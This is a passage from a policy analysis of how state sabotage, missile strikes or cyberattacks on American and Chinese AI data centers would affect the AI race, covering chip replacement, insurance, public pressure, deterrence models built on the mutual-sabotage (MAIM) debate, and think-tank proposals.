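The companies also use different chips. Google uses its own, Amazon installs its Trainium chips, and Meta, Microsoft and SpaceXAI mainly use Nvidia's. A lab that has written its training software for one kind of chip would have to adapt it before moving to another.

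Spare capacity is scarce too. *Securing the Stack* (2026), from the Washington think tank American Security Project, notes that full protection against failure means duplicating the whole system, including the power supply, cooling and AI chips. Only about 1 percent of data center capacity is available. At Epoch's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, a duplicate of Colossus 2 would cost about $47 billion, and its chips would sit idle.

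A lab could instead take over chips that other customers are using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a large reserve. But it adds that their share may grow substantially within a few years, so the reserve is likely to shrink.

The owners of those chips would have to agree, or the government would have to compel them. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders. A bill before Congress, H.R. 5927, would extend powers under the act to designated AI projects. Beijing could reassign chips without a new law, but it would have about a seventh as many.

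### When separate labs fail together

American labs are less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. A failure in the central software of a provider that rents to several labs could interrupt work at many sites without damaging any building.

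Companies that look separate also buy from the same suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, including some at airlines, hospitals and banks. The failure was accidental, and most victims recovered within days. Sabotage of a shared supplier could be harder to undo.

Public utilities are another shared weakness. In February 2024 the US agency that defends civilian networks reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American energy, water, transportation and communications networks for at least five years. It believed they meant to disrupt those networks in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 victims, according to American Security Project. An industry divided among several labs copes best with an attack on one building, but hackers who used such access in several regions on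 the same day could stop separate labs together.

### Finished models and unfinished ones

Destroying a data center does not destroy a model that its owner has copied elsewhere. No attack could destroy DeepSeek's released models, because people all over the world have downloaded them. Similarly, if China had stolen an American model's weights, bombing a Chinese data center would not undo the theft, although it would leave China with fewer chips to run the model on.

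A model still in training is easier to lose. The lab periodically saves snapshots of the weights and other data it needs to resume. If it keeps them only in the building where it trains the model, an attack can destroy them all. If it has sent them elsewhere, it loses only the work since the last snapshot it sent, but it still needs a comparable cluster to finish training.

Suppose a training run needs 100 days on a very large site and an attack destroys the site on day 60. The lab has a snapshot from day 59 in another city, and the best replacement site it can find is a quarter of the size. The remaining 41 days of work would take 164 days, and the model would be finished 124 days late. Without the snapshot, the lab would have to repeat all 100 days on the smaller site and would finish 360 days late.

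Tampering can do more harm than a fire. If a lab discovers after two months that someone has corrupted a training run, it has to go back to the last clean snapshot, if it can tell which one that is, and repeat everything since.

### What limits repair

The supply of chips is growing so fast that the United States could, in theory, replace a large loss quickly. Epoch AI finds that the AI computing power sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If a country's stock of chips grows at that rate and deliveries continue after an attack, the country would replace its lost chips as follows.

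| Loss | Right after the attack | After 9 months | After 18 months | After 27 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the chips, stock doubling every 9 months | 50% | 75% | 88% | 94% |
| 90% of the chips, stock doubling every 9 months | 10% | 55% | 78% | 89% |
| Half the chips, stock doubling every 18 months | 50% | 65% | 75% | 82% |

The percentages compare the country's computing power with what it would have had without the attack. The first two rows are closer to the American position. The third is hypothetical, but it shows what slower supply would mean for China.

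China would struggle to replace lost chips because Huawei is very short of the memory needed to make them. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China makes for it, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI.

Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power China then had. A Chinese lab that lost smuggled chips would have to smuggle in new ones while Washington would be watching the routes more closely.

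The United States and China both depend on Taiwan for chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A war over the island would delay replacement chips for everyone except Huawei's customers. But Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The estimate is based on tables of what industries buy from one another, so it describes the whole economy rather than the labs.

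New chips also need a building and electricity. Epoch AI found that buildings at Horinger took about two years on average from the start of the outer shell to running at nearly full capacity. It assumes that fitting servers into a finished building takes three months. Repairs would therefore be much quicker after an attack that ruined only the computers than after one that also destroyed the building.

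Electrical equipment can also hold up a repair. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and American utilities have recently waited two to four years for some of them. China is the world's largest producer, so it could probably replace its own sooner. The United States is already short of power for new sites. The American Security Project cites an estimate that 60 percent of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was stalled in May 2026. Nvidia's fast deliveries would do little for an owner without a power connection.

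The United States could replace chips faster than China could, but China could probably replace grid equipment faster. An attacker who knew this would target chips in China and grid equipment in the United States.

### A simulation of strikes on both countries

A 2026 simulation compared how long missile strikes on AI hardware would delay each country's progress toward superintelligence. Delaney mentored its author, who also thanked Khoja for comments, so the work is not fully independent of the earlier debate. The simulation still counts against part of the case for MAIM.

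The simulation sets a target for the amount of calculation a country needs to train an extremely capable model, adjusted for improvements in software. It then projects each country's supply of chips. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's computing power and has 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming Washington will have partly closed off imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. Software improves faster when labs have more chips for experiments. The simulation then removes some of the chips and calculates how much later the country reaches the target.

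| What the attacker destroys | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90% of existing computing power | Little delay, because new chips soon outnumber those lost |
| The main advanced chip factories in Taiwan and China | Nearly ten times the delay at its peak, but much less if the strike comes late |
| Both | Not much more delay at the peak, but the strike stays effective for longer |
| 90% of existing chips, then 90% of new ones every month | Much the longest delay |

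Overall, the author expects such attacks to delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No strike in the final year before its arrival delayed it by more than three years.

The country under attack can also respond by giving its remaining chips to one lab. In the simulation, the leading lab receives 90 percent of surviving and new chips and uses them only for research. This nearly offsets the effect of the combined strike on data centers and factories. After a lighter attack on the factories alone, the leading lab can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime. A country with many private AI companies therefore has a good reserve of chips, but only if its government can take control of those chips after an attack.

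The simulation concludes that a Chinese first strike against the United States would be almost infeasible. China would have to hit many more targets than the United States, with forces much less able to reach them. Destroying the factories that supply American labs would also cut off chips that China's own labs depend on, and an American counterstrike of similar size would leave China further behind than before. The United States has fewer targets to hit and better means of reaching them, but it would still have to destroy several dozen sites in a nuclear-armed country, and China would eventually rebuild.

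These results depend on generous assumptions about recovery. In the simulation, the defender spends whatever is necessary to keep building, although the author concedes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to put billions of dollars into likely targets. The leading lab also receives chips in the same month as the attack and does not have to adapt its software to them. Information about Chinese data centers is sparse, so the figures for China are less reliable than those for the United States.

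The simulation also covers only physical destruction, and China would be more likely to use hackers or insiders. The author expects defenders to learn from such attacks, because a hidden software flaw stops working once the software's owner finds and fixes it. It is still unknown how much delay covert sabotage would cause. If sabotage stopped the leading American lab for six months, total American computing power would hardly change, but China might use the time to catch up.

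### Investors, insurers and voters

A country that could rebuild after an attack might still prefer to end the conflict. American labs and their landlords depend on private investors, who can sell their shares the morning after an attack. President Trump announced new tariffs in April 2025 and suspended most of them for 90 days a week later, after stock and bond prices had fallen sharply. He raised tariffs on China at the same time but cut them in May. This suggests that markets can change an American president's mind quickly, though after an attack he could blame a foreign enemy for the losses, which he could not do with his own tariffs.

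RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* similarly warns that if the United States supported Taiwanese resistance to a Chinese takeover, losing the island's chips could bring long economic turbulence that would be "politically unsustainable".

Insurance may not cover the damage. Commercial property policies usually exclude war, and an insurer may apply the exclusion to a covert attack. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion in losses from NotPetya, the 2017 malware that the US government blamed on Russia's military. Its insurers refused to pay, citing war exclusions. Merck won in the New Jersey courts, but the dispute did not fully end until 2024. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks. The American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what the US government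 owes to privately owned American AI sites in other countries, or who is liable if an enemy disrupts them.

The industry as a whole could afford a large uninsured loss. Spending on AI equipment and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, and replacing Colossus 2 would take about 5 percent of one year's spending. A single company might not have the money, or might not want to rebuild on the same spot. Its foreign customers could also turn to Huawei or Alibaba if American data centers became regular targets, and voters living near a data center would have another reason to oppose it.

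Chinese labs have less money of their own. Epoch AI finds that the six leading Chinese AI firms earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. They would need the state to pay for rebuilding. Beijing can tell banks to lend and state funds to buy falling shares, as those funds did after the American tariffs of April 2025.

The Chinese government still faces public pressure. In late 2022 it abandoned its strict Covid controls within weeks of protests in several cities, after enforcing them for nearly three years at great economic cost. It could probably bear the loss of a data center for longer than the American government could, since few Chinese citizens would notice, but the difference is one of degree.

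### Secrecy and public anger

A closed state's secrecy about its losses can also mislead an attacker. CSIS expects Beijing to conceal its weaknesses and strengths in AI so that Washington cannot predict what it will do. An American agency that sabotaged a Chinese data center might never learn how much damage it had done, and could stop too early or strike again unnecessarily.

Secrecy gives Beijing more freedom to let an attack pass, because people at home can't demand revenge for a loss they don't know about. A government that discloses its losses faces more pressure to respond. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed border. India announced the deaths of 20 soldiers within a day, and public anger brought calls to boycott Chinese goods. Two weeks after the clash the Indian government banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok.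 China admitted to four deaths only in February 2021.

India's public losses made it harder for its government to do nothing. An attack on an American lab could have the same effect, and Congress and the press would urge the president to respond instead of giving in. That would partly offset the pressure from investors, although the two could conflict for months.

The comparison has limits, because people died at Galwan, while sabotage of a data center might kill no one. Americans might also care less about a rich technology company than about a government agency. A survey experiment could test this by describing the same attack to two groups and changing only the victim. Without such a test, nobody can be confident that private ownership would weaken public support for retaliation. Anger might also depend on whether the attack cut off services that people use every day, so a company with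 hundreds of millions of customers could draw more sympathy than a little-known government laboratory.

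## Whether a threat to retaliate in kind is believable

After an attack on an American AI lab, voters might push the president to retaliate while investors push for calm. People who call Western labs a soft target predict that the president would not sabotage the rival's AI in return, because the rival could attack the same exposed labs again.

### When a state carries out its threat

Suppose a rival has sabotaged a Western lab, and the Western government must decide whether to retaliate in kind, as it had threatened. In a simple model, it goes ahead if

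D + R > q × L

- D is the expected damage to the rival's AI, which the Western government counts as a gain.
- R is the value of keeping its word, mainly that other states will believe its next threat.
- q is the chance that the rival answers with further sabotage.
- L is the Western government's own expected loss from that answer.

The numbers in this example are invented. A Western attack has a 50 percent chance of destroying something worth 8 to the rival, so the expected loss D is 0.5 × 8 = 4. An attack on Western labs has an 80 percent chance of destroying something worth 12.5, so the expected loss L is 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. Each side values keeping its word at 2, and the chance of a reply is 0.8.

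| Case | Gain (D + R) | Expected cost (q × L) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The West, starting figures | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | Holds back |
| The rival, with the figures reversed | 10 + 2 = 12 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | Acts |
| The West, with its labs half as easy to hit | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.8 × 5 = 4 | Acts |
| The West, with both sides equally hard to hit (0.5) and Western AI worth 16 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 | Holds back |

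With the starting figures, the rival would carry out its threat and the West would not, which matches the soft-target argument. Halving the chance of hitting Western labs makes the Western threat believable, and a government could do this without owning any labs.

In the last case, Western labs are no softer than the rival's, but the West still holds back because it has more to lose. A lead in AI can therefore weaken a country's threat to retaliate by itself. This matters because the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, by Epoch AI's estimates. Nationalizing the labs would not change this, since a government project would be worth just as much to the country.

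In the starting case of this example, the West holds back only because its labs are both softer and more valuable than the rival's. If Western AI were worth only 8, like the rival's, the expected loss would fall to 5.12 and the West would act, even with its labs as soft as before. If Western AI were still worth 12.5 but its labs were as hard to hit as the rival's, the expected loss would fall to 5 and the West would also act.

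A believable threat can also be too small to deter. In the third case, the rival knows that the West will retaliate and inflict a loss of 4. But its own attack on Western labs has a 40 percent chance of destroying something worth 12.5, so the expected damage is 5. If the rival counts that damage as an equal gain, it still benefits from attacking. Certain retaliation would outweigh the gain only if the chance of success fell below 32 percent.

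The rival may also be wrong about how vulnerable Western labs are. Former employees and reporters have publicly described the weaknesses of American labs, while improvements get less attention. Suppose an attack on Western labs has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, but the rival thinks the chance is 80 percent. It expects the West to hold back, so it attacks, and the West retaliates. An outdated reputation for weak security could start an exchange that neither side would have chosen with better information.

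The chance of a further reply, q, is probably the hardest number to estimate. With the starting figures, the West would act if it put q below 60 percent. Iran launched no publicly known matching counterstrike after Stuxnet, though its hackers later attacked American banks. The model also covers only one reply, while a real exchange might go on for several rounds or end with a phone call between leaders.

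### Making a promise hard to break

The economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is the classic account of how states make threats believable. Schelling pointed out that a state making this kind of threat usually hopes never to carry it out, because doing so would hurt the state itself. It can make the threat more believable by giving up some of its freedom to back down. In the model, this raises R, the value to the West of keeping its word. With the other starting figures unchanged, the West would retaliate if R rose from 2 to more than 4.

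Schelling's best-known example of a believable threat is the American garrison in West Berlin during the Cold War. A few thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but their deaths would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war. The United States has no equivalent commitment to its AI labs. Private ownership may make a threat to retaliate less believable, because a rival can tell itself that it is attacking a company and not the country.

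Washington could change that without buying the labs. It could declare that it would treat sabotage of a leading lab as an attack on the United States, or put federal staff inside the largest data centers. Congress could require a response by law. But each step has a drawback. A government that has promised to respond may have to act on an ambiguous incident, such as a fire that might have been an accident.

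Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into small steps. Nobody believes that a state would start a major war over a few stolen files, but it might take a small step and then another. Hendrycks and Khoja apply the same idea to AI when they recommend escalating sabotage that begins with mild disruption. But mild disruption does less harm to a lab's owner, so it may not deter anyone.

A state can also create a risk that it does not fully control. If an exchange of sabotage might accidentally lead to war, each side has reason to avoid the exchange even if neither would choose war. The risk puts more pressure on whichever side fears an accidental war more, and that fear depends little on how exposed its labs are.

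### Why an open society may fear the reply more

*Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018), by the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell, made an early version of the soft-target argument. It argues that the United States kept coming off worse in cyber operations such as theft, leaks, propaganda and the flooding of websites because authoritarian states can exploit its weaknesses more easily than it can exploit theirs. It traces those weaknesses to free speech, privacy, the rule of law, innovative firms, lightly regulated markets and heavy reliance on digital systems.

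In the model, Goldsmith and Russell's argument raises L for the whole country. A president who considers sabotaging a Chinese data center has to weigh possible losses at American hospitals, banks and power companies as well as at OpenAI. Better security at the labs would not reduce the losses elsewhere, so the argument would still be a reason to doubt Western threats even if every lab reached SL5.

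Their argument is about openness and regulation more than ownership. They also wrote mostly about operations well short of destroying anything, which the United States could tolerate more easily than losing a leading lab. The gap may also have narrowed since 2018. Chinese cities depend on mobile payments as heavily as any in the West, and the state relies on digital systems to monitor and govern the population, so Beijing also has a lot to lose from a wider exchange.

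### Answering with something else

A Western government that fears for its labs does not have to retaliate in kind. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as ways to put pressure on a rival over AI without attacking its AI program. Suppose sanctions would cost the rival 7 and the rival would answer with trade restrictions costing the West 5. With R at 2 and q at 0.8 as before, the gain is 9 (7 + 2) and the expected cost is 4 (0.8 × 5), so the West would impose the sanctions. A broader threat to harm the rival is therefore believable even in the starting case, where a threat to sabotage its AI is not.

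Labs that are easy to sabotage can also weaken the broader threat. If the rival answered the sanctions by sabotaging Western labs again, the expected cost would return to 8, just below the gain of 9. A Western government would have to judge whether the rival was willing to move from trade back to sabotage.

The United States has often responded to cyberattacks with measures other than cyberattacks. In January 2015 President Obama imposed sanctions on North Korea after the attack on Sony Pictures, and in December 2016 he expelled 35 Russian officials over interference in that year's election. The United States has been more cautious with China. In July 2021 it and its allies publicly blamed hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security for breaking into Microsoft email servers around the world, but announced no sanctions. China's larger economy lets it do more damage in reply, so Beijing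 has some grounds for thinking that Washington would again do little. But wrecking an AI lab is much more serious than stealing email, so Washington might respond more strongly.

China can also retaliate in other ways. In April 2025 it answered new American tariffs partly by requiring licenses to export seven rare earth metals, which manufacturers need for strong magnets. Some carmakers ran short within weeks. By July, Washington had lifted recent limits on sales of chip-design software to China as part of a trade truce. Beijing got this result without targeting an American lab, so its threat to retaliate would remain strong even if the labs became much harder to hit.

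Nuclear weapons are the extreme case of cross-domain retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A president is very unlikely to use a nuclear weapon over a damaged data center, but even a tiny chance of nuclear war would give China reason to keep its sabotage limited and deniable. Hendrycks and Khoja add that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly what would bring a severe response. This is only weak evidence that vague threats work, because rivals may have other reasons for leaving the grid alone.

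Cross-domain retaliation, such as sanctions, cannot restore a lost lead. If a rival gained eight months by sabotaging American labs, sanctions might make it poorer, but it would keep the eight months. It might even accept heavy sanctions to catch up. Sabotaging the rival's labs enough to delay them by eight months would restore the old gap. For a state that cares mainly about who reaches superintelligence first, retaliation in kind therefore has a benefit that no other response provides.

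### When the attacker is hard to identify

Retaliation requires knowing whom to hit. In the third case in the table, the West gains 6 from retaliating and expects to lose 4. If it is only 60 percent sure that the rival was responsible, and gains nothing by hitting an innocent state, its expected gain falls to 0.6 × 6 = 3.6. That is less than the expected loss, so it holds back. It needs to be more than two-thirds sure to act, even before counting the harm of attacking the wrong country.

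Governments can often reach that level of confidence, but it takes time. The FBI publicly blamed North Korea for the Sony attack in less than a month. The United States took about eight months to blame Russia's military for the NotPetya malware of June 2017. That is longer than the lead Wildeford and Delaney thought the United States had over China in 2025. They also expect advanced AI to make attackers harder to identify, because it could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns.

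Private ownership can slow the identification of an attacker because the company holds the evidence and may be reluctant to show investigators or the public how badly it was protected. A state-run program would share its records with the intelligence services automatically. A rule requiring labs to report incidents quickly and preserve their records would remove much of the difference.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that their thesis holds even if a state cannot identify who sabotaged its superintelligence project, because a state that expects such a project to fail has less reason to start one.

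### Companies cannot hit back

No Western lab could legally carry out a threat to retaliate in kind. American law makes it a crime to break into someone else's computers, even in self-defense, and bills in Congress that would have let companies hack back in limited ways did not become law. Losses at OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore lead to retaliation in kind only if the government decided to retaliate.

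Private ownership can make retaliation more likely, because a government may count a private company's loss as less than its own. If the government counted only 60 percent of the loss in the starting case, L would fall from 10 to 6 and the expected cost to 4.8, and the West would retaliate. Critics of private labs rarely consider this possibility. The effect is weaker today than it would have been a few years ago, because so much of the American stock market depends on AI that a president would feel most of the loss directly.

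Labs that expect to be the next target would also lobby the government to hold back, and firms such as Apple and Tesla, which have large businesses in China, would probably do the same. Chinese companies can ask for restraint too, but only in private, and Beijing can ignore them more easily.

The state owns the weapons it would retaliate with. American military hackers work for Cyber Command, which would keep working after an attack on an AI lab. In nuclear strategy, a threat to retaliate is believable when a state could still strike back after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney think it is unclear whether a state would keep that ability after an attack using advanced AI. But an attack on a private lab alone would leave most of that ability intact, at least as long as the military does not depend on the lab's models for its operations. A government that merged its AI development with its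 offensive cyber forces would risk losing both in the same attack.

### Allies

Many Western AI facilities are in allied countries, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Allies can strengthen a threat by joining sanctions, which raises D. They can also weaken it, because a rival might answer an American attack by hitting a data center in Japan or the Gulf, which its weapons can reach more easily. Allied governments would ask Washington to consider their losses before acting.

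An attack on an ally's AI facility raises the old question of how much danger one country will accept on another's behalf. In 2021 NATO's members agreed that a series of serious cyberattacks could in some circumstances count as an armed attack and trigger the alliance's promise of mutual defense. They would decide case by case, so a rival cannot be sure when the promise applies. The promise did not cover the Iranian strikes on Amazon, because the Gulf states do not belong to NATO.

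When calculating D, Washington would also have to exclude the chips that Chinese companies rent in friendly countries such as Malaysia, so the rival is less exposed than its total computing power suggests.

### A fictional exchange

The scenario "AI 2027", which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines one such retaliation. China falls behind for lack of computing power and sends all its new AI chips to one enormous, heavily guarded site, which has about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power. In early 2027, Chinese agents steal the weights of the best model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company. The president responds by ordering cyberattacks on China's leading lab. By then the guarded site holds 40 percent of China's AI computing power, and its operators have cut it off from outside networks. The attacks do no serious immediate damage,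 and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

The president in this story does act, so the American threat is believable, but it fails because the Chinese site is hard to hit. In the model, cutting the chance of a successful Western attack from 50 to 10 percent would reduce D from 4 to 0.8, and the West would gain only 2.8 from retaliating, most of it from keeping its word. China protects itself here by denial, and American credibility matters little.

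The story is not evidence about the real China, where several developers compete and no such site is publicly known. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also assume that state direction leads to strong protection, which the apparent theft of data from the state supercomputing center in Tianjin calls into question. The story does show that for the usual claim about China to become true, Beijing would have to concentrate its chips in one place and guard them well, which would also give an attacker a single target.

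### Whether exposed labs restrain a race

Hendrycks and Khoja see exposure to attack as a restraint on both sides. They warn that a race between hidden, heavily hardened programs would lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation, and advise states to avoid hardening that a rival might see as a drastic step.

*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a RAND study by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raises a basic objection to this. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, who quote the study, it argues that a threat of sabotage might not stop a determined state. A state that gives in loses its program, so carrying on is no worse if the sabotage succeeds and much better if it fails. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly argues that sabotage would not hurt a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

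The objection is sound if the threat demands that a state give up AI development altogether, but weaker if the threat demands less. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to threaten sabotage over particular dangerous steps, above all an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Suppose ordinary AI development is worth 8 to a state, and recursion would raise this to 12. If a rival sabotages only states that attempt recursion, and has a 50 percent chance of wiping out the program, the attempt is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the state does better to stick with ordinary development. With these values, the threat works as long as the chance of successful sabotage is above one in three.

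With the same numbers, if sabotage has an 80 percent chance of success against a Western program but only a 20 percent chance against the rival's, recursion is worth 2.4 to the West, which holds back, and 9.6 to the rival, which goes ahead. Vulnerability may slow a race when both sides share it, but when it is unequal, only the softer side slows down. If the critics are right that Western labs are softer, the arrangement that Hendrycks and Khoja hope for would restrain the West but not China.

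The threat might also fail because it works only if the other side can comply, and the American government cannot easily do what the rival demands. Beijing could order DeepSeek to stop a research project, but Washington has no equally quick way to stop an American lab. The lab could cross a line Beijing had drawn before the White House had settled on a position. Private ownership is a real disadvantage here because it limits the government's power to restrain its own companies, not because it weakens their defenses.

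Exposed labs could also make a premature attack more likely, because a state risks less by acting on a mistaken suspicion when the target is easy to hit. Rehman and his colleagues warned that poor intelligence about a rival's progress might lead a state to strike too early, and the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold made a similar point about sudden advances that catch others off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that the danger exists but blame it on the race to superintelligence, and they think clearer warnings and inspections would reduce it. They think states with weak programs, such as Russia, might otherwise prefer outright war once they lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leader's models.

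Hardening could itself make sabotage more likely. While the West is moving its data centers underground, the rival can still hit the old ones, and it may decide to act before it loses the chance. Once the move is complete, the West would have less reason to fear retaliation and might be more willing to sabotage the rival first. In the starting case, if the chance of hitting Western labs fell to 10 percent, the West's expected loss from retaliation would be only 1. The rival could not know that the West had hardened its labs purely for defense.

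### Prevention instead of retaliation

Wildeford and Delaney tested the mutual sabotage thesis against seven features of nuclear deterrence that they think make retaliation almost certain. They concluded that AI sabotage clearly lacked four of these features and that the other three were uncertain.

| What makes nuclear retaliation dependable | Does it hold for sabotage of AI? |
|---|---|
| A clear act that calls for a response | No |
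| The victim can see the attack coming | No |
| The victim knows who attacked | No |
| The ability to strike back survives | Unclear |
| The strike back succeeds | Unclear |
| The weapon stays under its owner's control | Uncertain for advanced AI |
| Both sides understand the situation | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test for a thesis about prevention. They compare sabotage of AI to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the original paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argues in a passage that appears in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a rival that builds a vastly more powerful AI endangers other states' survival whether or not it keeps control of the AI.

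In the model, a preventive attacker has a far larger gain in place of R. Suppose China thinks that it would lose 100 if America had a monopoly on superintelligence, and that sabotage has a 30 percent chance of preventing this. Its expected gain from sabotage is 30. It would lose about 4 from retaliation in kind, so threatening this would make almost no difference, however believable the threat was. If China thinks this way, whether Western threats are credible matters much less than whether American labs can withstand an attack.

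Wildeford and Delaney are still right that a preventive attack also exposes the attacker to an overwhelming response, which is their strongest point. If Chinese leaders valued nuclear war at minus 1,000 and saw a 10 percent chance that sabotage would lead to it, the expected loss would be 100, more than three times the gain, so they might prefer to risk American dominance. Wildeford and Delaney think a missile strike on a data center would be harder to risk than a cyberattack. China would therefore probably start with deniable or minor-looking methods, and the labs' security against hackers and insiders matters most for those.

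The preventive argument also depends on Beijing being fairly sure that superintelligence is near and would be decisive. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a near-total loss of power if the United States gets there alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. They are one researcher's guesses, but he is sympathetic to parts of the thesis and still thinks the sequence probably won't happen.

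### How much protection to want

Delaney's recommendations depend on which outcome a government prefers. If it wants mutual sabotage to restrain the race, it should not aim for SL5 security, because rivals need to be able to see what its labs are doing and disrupt them with cyberattacks. A rival that could not hack a lab might bomb it instead. He also suggests putting data centers far from cities and military bases, so that a strike would kill fewer people and cause less escalation. If the government prefers to win the race, it should harden its data centers, learn to train models across many sites and commit itself to severe retaliation, while trying to persuade China that the government does not mean to crush it.

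A government following the first set of recommendations would need a middle level of protection that keeps terrorists and criminals away from the weights but still lets a determined state stop a dangerous project. On RAND's scale that is roughly SL4, which the most determined state operations can still defeat. Nobody could hit that level precisely, and the scale measures protection against theft, while this arrangement also requires that a state be able to sabotage the lab.

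The two weaknesses also affect each other. Delaney notes that China may see no need for sabotage if it can steal a leading model and keep up, so stronger protection for the weights could make sabotage more tempting. The counterargument is that China has far less computing power than the United States, so a stolen model might not keep it competitive. Either way, a government that wants to protect its labs against theft should protect them against sabotage at the same time, and not assume that one protection will provide the other.

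RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes another way out. It advises the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Mueller was one of the critics who wrote with Rehman, so the proposal develops a view already in the debate. In the model, resilience lowers the value a successful attack destroys, which reduces L without making a lab harder to enter. A rival could still do some damage and see what the lab was doing, so resilience seems less alarming than burying everything. But if a lab can recover in a week, a rival has no way to stop a project it fears, and Hendrycks and Khoja would see that as a loss.

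The choice may matter less for cyberattacks than these arguments suggest. Sulmeyer (2026) finds in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict what their operations would do, to work around their own governments' secrecy rules and to gather enough experts. If that remains true, both sides should discount threats to cripple an AI program by hacking. AI agents could supply the missing expertise, though they would not make the effects of an attack easier to predict.

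### American options against Chinese data centers

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published *Superpowers and AGI*, which discusses what the United States might do if China were about to reach AGI first. In it, Jacob Stokes, a national security official in the Obama administration, assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. He does not predict when it will arrive. Two press accounts, TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* and Wilkins's *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (2026), wrongly describe him as treating AGI as inevitable.

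Stokes lists diplomacy, espionage, cyberattack and, as the most dangerous option, missiles and bombs. He includes striking before China has AGI. Formally, he recommends only that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets AGI first. He thinks the United States could justify theft by pointing to China's own record, but he admits that American intelligence agencies have not organized themselves to steal technology in decades. At an event a week later, he said agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify an attack.

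These are preventive options, and they fit Hendrycks and Khoja's thesis better than any theory of retaliation. Stokes also weakens the case for the most drastic of them by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a country would still have to find profitable and effective uses for it. If he is right, a government would gain much less by destroying a rival's project. He adds that China's AI community has so far not pursued AGI the way Silicon Valley has.

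Wilkins quotes Stokes as saying that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." In the model, this is an estimate that q is low or that the reply would be small. If Chinese officials reason the same way, they may expect no large response to sabotaging American labs, and the two governments could enter an exchange of attacks that each thought was safe. TechRadar asks whether, if the United States bombed Chinese data centers, China would be entitled to bomb American ones for its own protection. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, called striking data centers over how China might use them in the future the height of recklessness, since it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

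China's state-run newspaper Global Times replied within days. Its commentary compares threatening force against civilian infrastructure to terrorism and accuses the think tank of keeping political space open for the most dangerous option. It notes that the think tank's founders include Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warns that such ideas could become official policy.

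The commentary notes that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and says the meaning of a strike on Chinese data centers "needs no elaboration". It does not threaten American labs or data centers. A newspaper commentary is easy to publish and does not commit the government to anything, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do. But when this writer wanted to make an American attack sound frightening, he or she chose the threat of nuclear war and did not mention that OpenAI or Anthropic were soft targets.
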